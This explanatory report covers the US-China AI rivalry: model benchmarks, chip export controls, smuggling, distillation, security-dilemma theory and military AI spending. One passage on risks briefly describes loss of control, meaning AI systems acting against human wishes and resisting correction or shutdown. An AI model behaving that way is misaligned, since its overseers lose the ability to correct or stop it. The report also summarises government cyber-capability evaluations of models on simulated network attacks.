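# The US-China AI arms race and the missing plans for managing AI risk and sharing its benefits

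## What do people mean by a US-China AI arms race?

The "US-China AI arms race" is a popular name for the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). The two countries produce most of the world's leading AI systems. Stanford HAI (2026), a Stanford University research institute, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The US and Chinese governments each regard the other as their main economic and military rival.

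People use "US-China AI arms race" to describe three different contests. Companies compete to build the best models, countries compete to grow richer through AI, and armed forces compete to use it in war. A country can lead in one contest and trail in another, so a claim that somebody is "winning" means little unless the speaker says which contest they mean.

### Models, markets and armed forces

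The contest over models concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a contract, whereas older AI systems usually did one job. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train models and run them for users. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, which is why chips matter so much to both countries. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI hold the lead. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that US export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) have helped them keep it by restricting China's access to the best American chips, though Chinese firms are finding workarounds.

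A trained model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, these models are rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. Chinese companies are especially strong in open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi all build them, and Stanford HAI noted that Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now publishes the weights of some of its flagships. The United States also has open-weight developers, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines, which released its first model in July 2026.

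The smartest model does not always win the economic contest. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Businesses were using cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service and saving the expensive ones for hard problems. OpenRouter's customers are developers, so its rankings are a poor guide to the whole market, but Fortune (2026) found the same habit in larger companies. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to Chinese models.

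The economic stakes include national income as well as sales of models. CEPA, a think tank, treats both national income and market share as measures of a country's technological strength. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) compares AI to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia, which did not. China's share of the world's manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900. Military power shifted towards the countries that industrialised. Nobody knows whether AI will have effects on that scale, but this history helps explain why governments treat a commercial contest as a matter of security.

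The military contest is over the use of AI in logistics, training, sorting intelligence, unmanned weapons and advice to commanders. Both countries have put AI at the core of their military modernisation, and each sees the other as its principal competitor, according to Qi Haotian in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

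### From China's 2017 plan to 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, combined all three aims in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic development, and it calls for AI to strengthen national defence. It set China the goals of keeping pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reaching a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025 and becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2019 the first Trump administration issued an order on maintaining American leadership in AI, and from 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025)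 records the two governments' agreement in November 2023 to hold talks, their first official meeting in Geneva six months later, and a joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 against giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Early in 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model drew the world's attention to Chinese developers. That July the White House published an action plan titled "Winning the Race", and China published a plan for global AI governance. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but both also moved to add restrictions. On October 16 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, and on November 16, according to the Washington think tank CNAS, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies.

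### When a rivalry is an arms race

Scholars of international relations use "arms race" more strictly than politicians and journalists do. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) defines it as a competitive peacetime build-up of arms by two states or coalitions, driven by conflicting aims or by fear of each other. The build-up is a race because each side arms in response to the other. States also buy weapons for other reasons, such as helping an industry or reducing unemployment. Huntington gives the example of the US Navy, which grew in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without regard to any other power.

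Huntington counted thirteen true arms races from 1840 onwards. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors judged that five had ended in war, three had ended through arms control, and most of the others had petered out.

In 1979, Michael D. Wallace proposed a numerical test for arms races. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but Wallace held that in an arms race, military competition drives two comparable powers to increase theirs by more than 10 percent a year, sometimes by 20 or 25. Scharre applied the test to AI in 2021 and found that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions but not the one on spending. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. That estimate is now old, and Scharre conceded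 that AI spending is hard to measure because AI systems can't be counted the way ships can, so his finding does not settle whether the two countries are in an arms race in 2026.

On either definition, only the military contest could be an arms race in the strict sense. Companies and trade officials in the two countries react to each other, but they are not stockpiling weapons. The word "race" also has critics, including contributors to the legal journal Lawfare who object that it implies a finish line.

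### The security dilemma

A rivalry can be dangerous without being an arms race. Scharre thought the term "security dilemma" described military AI better. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to feel safer make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but states seldom have such purely defensive options. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

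Suppose a company in one country builds an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its government wants the model so that banks and power stations at home can repair their systems. A rival government sees that the model could also find a way into its own banks and power stations, and it cannot know how the owner will use it. So it backs its own model, which gives the first country a reason to build a better one. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. Something similar happened in 2026, when, according to AsiaOne, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

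Jervis used two simple games to work out when states can escape the trap. In both, each country chooses either to hold back or to press ahead. The games differ in how a country ranks the four possible results, with 1 as the best:

| Result for a country | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It presses ahead, its rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both press ahead | 3 | 3 |
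| It holds back, its rival presses ahead | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, both countries like mutual restraint best, and each presses ahead only if it fears its rival will, to avoid the outcome in the bottom row. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each country most wants to press ahead while its rival holds back, so if they play only once, both press ahead. If they play repeatedly, restraint can be the better choice, because each country could lose future cooperation by pressing ahead.

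Jervis thought the main driver of the security dilemma was fear of being exploited by a rival that cheats. A state that could survive the cheating can wait and see instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Jervis also argued that cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack and when the two look different. In the software example, they are hard to tell apart because defenders and attackers search for the same flaws.

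It is unclear which model from game theory best describes the rivalry between the United States and China. Qi, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that military AI is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both powers want to shift the balance in their own favour as well as protect what they have. If Qi is right, the Prisoner's Dilemma is the closer match, and reassurance alone will not produce restraint. Each side would also need a way to detect cheating by the other.

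### The dangers that a joint plan would address

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report. According to a summary by IISD, a policy institute, the report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. A plan between Washington and Beijing would mostly concern risks that could hurt both countries, no matter where the harm started.

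One risk is misuse by third parties, such as criminals or terrorists who use AI to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Xiao Qian, who opens the Tsinghua collection, warns that small groups and even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, and a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

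Loss of control is a different kind of failure, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The danger comes from the system itself, so even a government with no enemy could face it from a model its own companies built.

The military risks are accidents and escalation. Accidents become more likely when forces deploy systems before testing them fully. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, so the case shows the danger of skipping tests but provides little evidence of whether foreign rivalry leads militaries to skip them.

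AI could escalate a conflict by speeding up military decisions. If one side lets machines decide how to react because they are faster than officers, the other may feel compelled to do the same, until fighting moves too quickly for leaders to stop it. Automated trading has caused similarly sudden crashes in financial markets, but regulators can suspend trading, and no regulator could suspend fighting between two armies. Xiao Qian adds that a government may be unable to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack, and may retaliate for an accident.

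### What would count as a shared plan and a fair share

A shared safety plan would need four parts. The governments would agree on which risks the plan covers. They would set thresholds, such as a level of hacking ability above which a model needs special handling. They would accept duties for models above those thresholds, such as testing a model before release, protecting its weights from theft or warning the other side of an accident. Finally, they would arrange checks, called verification, so that each could tell whether the other was keeping its commitments. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons identifies a danger and implies a duty, but it gives neither country a way to check on the other.

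Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground on which talks could build. Agreeing on the risks is hard, though, because common wording can hide disagreement. After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments spoke of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Liu's comparison of their accounts, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Washington meant a rivalry calm enough for trade deals, while Beijing also meant limits on competition and respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan. A safety plan that left "serious incident" or "human control" equally open to interpretation would risk the same problem.

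Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to AI, the resources to build it, or part of the wealth it creates. Whether an arrangement is equitable depends on who receives what, who decides, and on what conditions. Cheap access to a foreign company's model has some value, but much less than chips, trained engineers or a share of the profits. Who decides also matters, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes governments' growing demand for control over how companies build and use AI within their borders.

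A country that accepts another's AI may discover the conditions only later. Lawfare compares China's open-weight models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese firms supplied to poorer countries some twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and it took years and a second supplier, also Chinese, for the country to recover some bargaining power. Open weights cost the recipient almost nothing and nobody can take them back, which is an advantage over equipment that needs its maker's support. But a model is of little use without chips, data centres and services, and a country that gets all of those from one supplier could become as dependent as Ethiopia did.

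## How close is the contest in models, chips and money?

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones on broad sets of tests, and nearly as good at some kinds of coding. The gap in computing power is much wider. US export controls explain part of it, and people disagree about whether the controls are holding China back or helping it learn to do without American technology.

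### The best models

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that topped the index came from the United States. The best Chinese model lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results made it look as good as American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included some non-public tests, which developers could not easily train on, and V4 Pro did worse on those. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautioned that CAISI probably has a political agenda. However, CAISI committed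 to its tests before seeing the results, which limited its ability to pick tests that would give the result it wanted.

In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | GPT-5.5 (US) | Mythos Preview (US) |
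| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser's software | 21.4 | – | 40.7 | 57.2 |

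American and Chinese models score almost the same in mathematics and science because they all answer nearly every question correctly. On PortBench and ExploitBench, which are harder, the American models score about twice as high or more.

Headline figures can therefore mislead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But the size of the gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2 is one point behind GPT-5.5 in school mathematics and 36 points behind on PortBench.

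The case that China has caught up rests mainly on Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both only weeks old, at front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3* offers a more cautious guess, that the gap had shrunk to three to five months.

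K3 was much weaker at hacking. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The most serious result on ExploitBench is being able to run any code on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the strongest American models did in 20 of 41 tasks on average. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, though, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

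The blogger scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with American models on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. None of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published covered hacking, biology or chemistry, so they could not have revealed K3's weakness in those areas.

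K3 probably marks the narrowest gap so far between US and Chinese models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI and CAISI both borrow from item response theory, a method examiners use to work out how able students are and how hard each question is. Every model gets an ability, θ, and every task gets a difficulty, δ. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task is

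p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales the abilities so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A difference of 460 points makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

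To convert the gap from points to months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better. The lag is the time since that date, and Epoch averages it over every day. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, by then 14 months old.

Small changes in how catching up is defined can change the estimated lag by months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, applied a similar method to open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this roughly compares China with the United States. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of their statistical resamples. The lag was four months under that generous rule and six months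 when they required the open model's best estimate to be higher. The average difference was 8 points on the ECI. Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take about seven months.

All these methods rely on release dates, and American companies sometimes hold their strongest models back. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic gave it a limited release on April 7, and Fable 5, a model of similar strength, followed in June. A ranking of generally available models would have missed more than three months of Anthropic's progress. Edwards and Emberson warn that their figure probably understates the gap for this reason. scaling01 thinks American companies also test more thoroughly for safety before a release, which could hide another month of progress.

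The usual lag measures how long ago American models passed the level that Chinese models have now, so it doesn't change when an American company makes a sudden leap. Governments may care more about how long China would need to match today's best American model. By extending the trends on the ECI, scaling01 predicted in July that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos, but it suggests that China could need much longer than five months to match the best American model, even if the usual lag is five months.

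### Chips, money and electricity

America's lead over China is far larger in compute than in models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Each of the biggest American cloud companies owned more than that, and China's share has fallen over time. The estimate covers chips bought by customers in mainland China, so it excludes those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

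Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

AI chips need a steady supply of data from fast memory stacked close to the processor (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM), and Huawei doesn't have enough of it. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow, but it still projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, those gaps would leave Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its entire domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 percent. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking its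 circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of that kind is not due until 2030.

The United States also leads in private investment in AI. Stanford's 2026 index put the US total at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Private investment is an incomplete measure of China's effort, because the Chinese state also finances AI and chips, and Chinese investors put more of their money into applying AI than into building models. Chinese model companies are still small businesses. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, although that figure has doubled every year since 2022. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

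China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites a study in *Nature Sustainability*, which estimated that the largest American data centres used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours in a year. China's plentiful power can partly offset less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of them.

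### Export controls from 2019 to the H200

The controls began in 2019, according to Asia Times (2026), when the United States barred the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines, which print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the US government banned exports of Nvidia's high-end AI chips to China. A year later it extended the limits on machines to the better models of an older type, deep ultraviolet.

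Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of one, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them to resume that summer. In December 2025 it let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* called this a complete U-turn. Chinese companies could not order the chips until several months later, and then only for specific institutions and uses.

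By May 2026, Washington had approved the sale of H200 chips to China but Beijing was holding up the deal, Aidan Powers-Riggs noted in DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In the same forum, Lizzi C. Lee described a dispute inside the Chinese government. China's top AI companies wanted the chips, particularly for work that domestic chips could not do, while security officials feared that buying them would deepen dependence on the United States.

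American opponents of the sale had the opposite fear, that it would mainly help China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. That would help Chinese companies close the gap in models and build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

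### The rule issued before the Shenzhen summit

The ban on selling chips to China still let a Chinese company rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand and train its models there. The Commerce Department issued its November 16 rule to narrow this gap, just as President Trump set off for a summit with President Xi in Shenzhen.

The rule restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must apply for US licences, because Washington sees a higher risk that chips there will end up in China. Systems used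 by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. The rule also repealed a Biden-era global licensing system, but this changed little because the Commerce Department had said in early 2025 that it would not enforce the system.

How much the rule restricts will depend on officials. "Significant volumes" is a flexible phrase, and *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The administration is also divided. Reuters reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Lutnick's department to release it. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November.

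In *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), The Straits Times expected the US rule to hurt Chinese companies that train their models in overseas data centres. Nvidia began warning its customers not to rent chips to China. The Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen went ahead despite the rule. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a brief hug and warm speeches but no settlement of the dispute over chips.

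### China's replies

China has responded mainly by buying from its own suppliers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI server hardware fell from a claimed peak of 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese suppliers reached 41 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei will have about 50 percent of the market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 percent. Both sources show Nvidia losing share quickly, but they must define the market differently, because Park puts Nvidia's share at 39 percent in 2024, a year before Tom's Hardware puts it at 55 percent.

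Market share can overstate how much computing power Chinese chips provide. Tom's Hardware put China's data-centre chips five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and its American rival AMD. Software is another handicap. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a mature set of tools called CUDA, whereas Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

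China can use rare earths to put pressure on the United States because it refines most of the world's supply. Manufacturers use these metals in powerful magnets, motors and electronics. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, traces the current truce to a meeting in Busan in October 2025. At that meeting, each side pledged not to take steps that the other saw as a major escalation, especially US controls on chips and chip-making equipment and Chinese controls on rare earths, magnets and critical minerals. China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. The two governments have since extended their broader trade truce to January 10, 2027, according to Ng.

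This arrangement makes each new American restriction riskier. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bloomberg reported that Xi might retaliate against the November rule. Triolo thinks both governments have overused supply chains as weapons and that each control makes another more likely. He says some people in Washington hope the United States can end its dependence on Chinese rare earths quickly and painlessly, and he thinks they are wrong. China could also withhold AI technology under the export controls it proposed in October.

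### Smuggling

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. The data cannot prove this, but officials and lawmakers in Washington already had specific suspicions of smuggling. Since 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips.

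The investigation became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia soon reinstated him, and on December 3 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before.

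Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. He said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. He also denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy.

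Senators of both parties were unsatisfied. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know why the government had let Nvidia put profits before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang's testimony makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens, but it does not establish how many chips have got through.

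### Distillation

Distillation offers a way round a shortage of chips. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for all the research and computing behind them.

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. In July Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones, and that it did not condone intellectual property theft. Asia Times reported that the United States might impose sanctions on Moonshot for distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic has repeatedly said it traced distillation attacks to Chinese companies.

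It is much harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. scaling01 looked for an unnatural acceleration and found that, since around August to October 2025, Chinese companies' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than those of American companies, which had more compute and better models. Distillation would explain this, but it is also easier to repeat what others have already worked out, and developers can train specifically for the skills that popular tests measure. scaling01 also had little confidence in the estimate.

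K3's uneven results may be another sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why the model did so much worse at hacking than at other things. A developer can only copy the answers it gets, and the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests. But Fable 5 was only 37 days old when Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stages of training, but hardly to build the whole model.

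Chinese engineers have also reduced the computing their models need in ways that don't involve copying an American model's answers. Asia Times points to "mixture of experts", which uses only the most relevant parts of a model for each query, and "sparse attention", which focuses the model on the most relevant parts of a long text.

### Have the controls slowed China or spurred it on?

Chinese companies' behaviour is good evidence that the controls hurt. They have rented chips in Southeast Asia and bought them through smugglers and shell companies, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei could supply what they needed. Lee, in the DigiChina forum, thought the compute shortage might become bad enough for Beijing to accept more American chips despite its security worries. CFR expects the shortage to get worse because China's demand for compute is growing exponentially. It calculates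 that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

A shortage of compute can hold a country back even when its best model is good. Companies need chips to train models, but also to test new ideas and run the models for customers. As scaling01 argues, in a serious conflict it would matter whether a country had a million of the latest chips or only older, slower ones, because its chips determine how many copies of a model it can run and how fast they work.

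The Chinese argument is that the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Asia Times found a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The state newspaper Global Times argues that Washington has given up on defeating China in one blow and now wants to prolong its own advantage. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models, gives some support to the argument that the controls are strengthening China. It reports that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and that Chinese companies have begun to run strong models on Huawei and Cambricon chips and have trained some models on domestic chips. According to the paper, scarcity probably also prompted many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have published.

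Hugging Face's evidence is a correlation, and China wanted its own chip industry before 2022. Beijing also delayed purchases of the H200 when Washington was willing to sell, so part of Nvidia's decline in China is Beijing's choice. But the controls gave Chinese firms a strong reason to buy chips they would otherwise have avoided, and those sales help Huawei and its rivals pay for better ones. The controls are probably slowing Chinese AI companies now and strengthening Chinese chipmakers over the longer term. Whether that benefits the United States on balance depends on how soon the most important AI advances arrive. If they come before about 2030, when Huawei should still be far behind, the delay is worth more than in a contest that lasts decades.

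The lag between Chinese and American models doesn't clearly show whether the chip controls have worked. It shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to between about four and eight months in mid-2026, while the controls were in force. This may mean the controls failed, or the lag might have shrunk even faster without them. Chinese developers also still had access to American chips that they had bought legally, rented abroad or smuggled. The November rule should make renting harder. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that will strengthen the case that limited compute was holding them back. If a Chinese company instead trains a model as good as K3 entirely on Chinese chips, that will be the best evidence so far for self-sufficiency.

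## Are the two militaries racing to use AI?

The American and Chinese militaries are both adopting AI quickly, and each is preparing for a possible war with the other. It is less clear that they are in an arms race in the strict sense. They buy much of their AI for reasons other than their rivalry, and the largest American spending figure is a budget request that Congress looks unlikely to grant in full.

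### What the United States is buying

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become "AI-first". The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, began seven projects as part of its strategy (Department of War 2026). In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from planning campaigns to striking targets. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The strategy doesn't describe any of the seven as a cyber project, but it also refers to classified initiatives.

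The project with the most users is GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million soldiers and civilians. Google's Gemini came first, in December 2025, and the Pentagon announced that xAI's Grok would follow, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Early users gave GenAI.mil mixed reviews.

The largest funding requests are for drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the total drone request at $75 billion, including technology to counter enemy drones.

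The request was about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG had received the year before, but that ratio exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure covers all the department's unmanned systems, including training and maintenance. Some of that spending was presumably in other budgets before.

Most of the money may never arrive, because only $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported in November that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" to use it. The Pentagon had prepared for a shortfall by June, when it was willing to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones,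 according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026).

### What China is buying

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation gives forces modern machinery, and informatisation connects them through networks and data. The third stage, "intelligentized" warfare, uses AI to analyse the data so commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. In a war, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would aim to paralyse its enemy by attacking the sensors, communications and command posts that link enemy forces. The PLA is still developing the doctrine for intelligentized warfare, according to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China's military.

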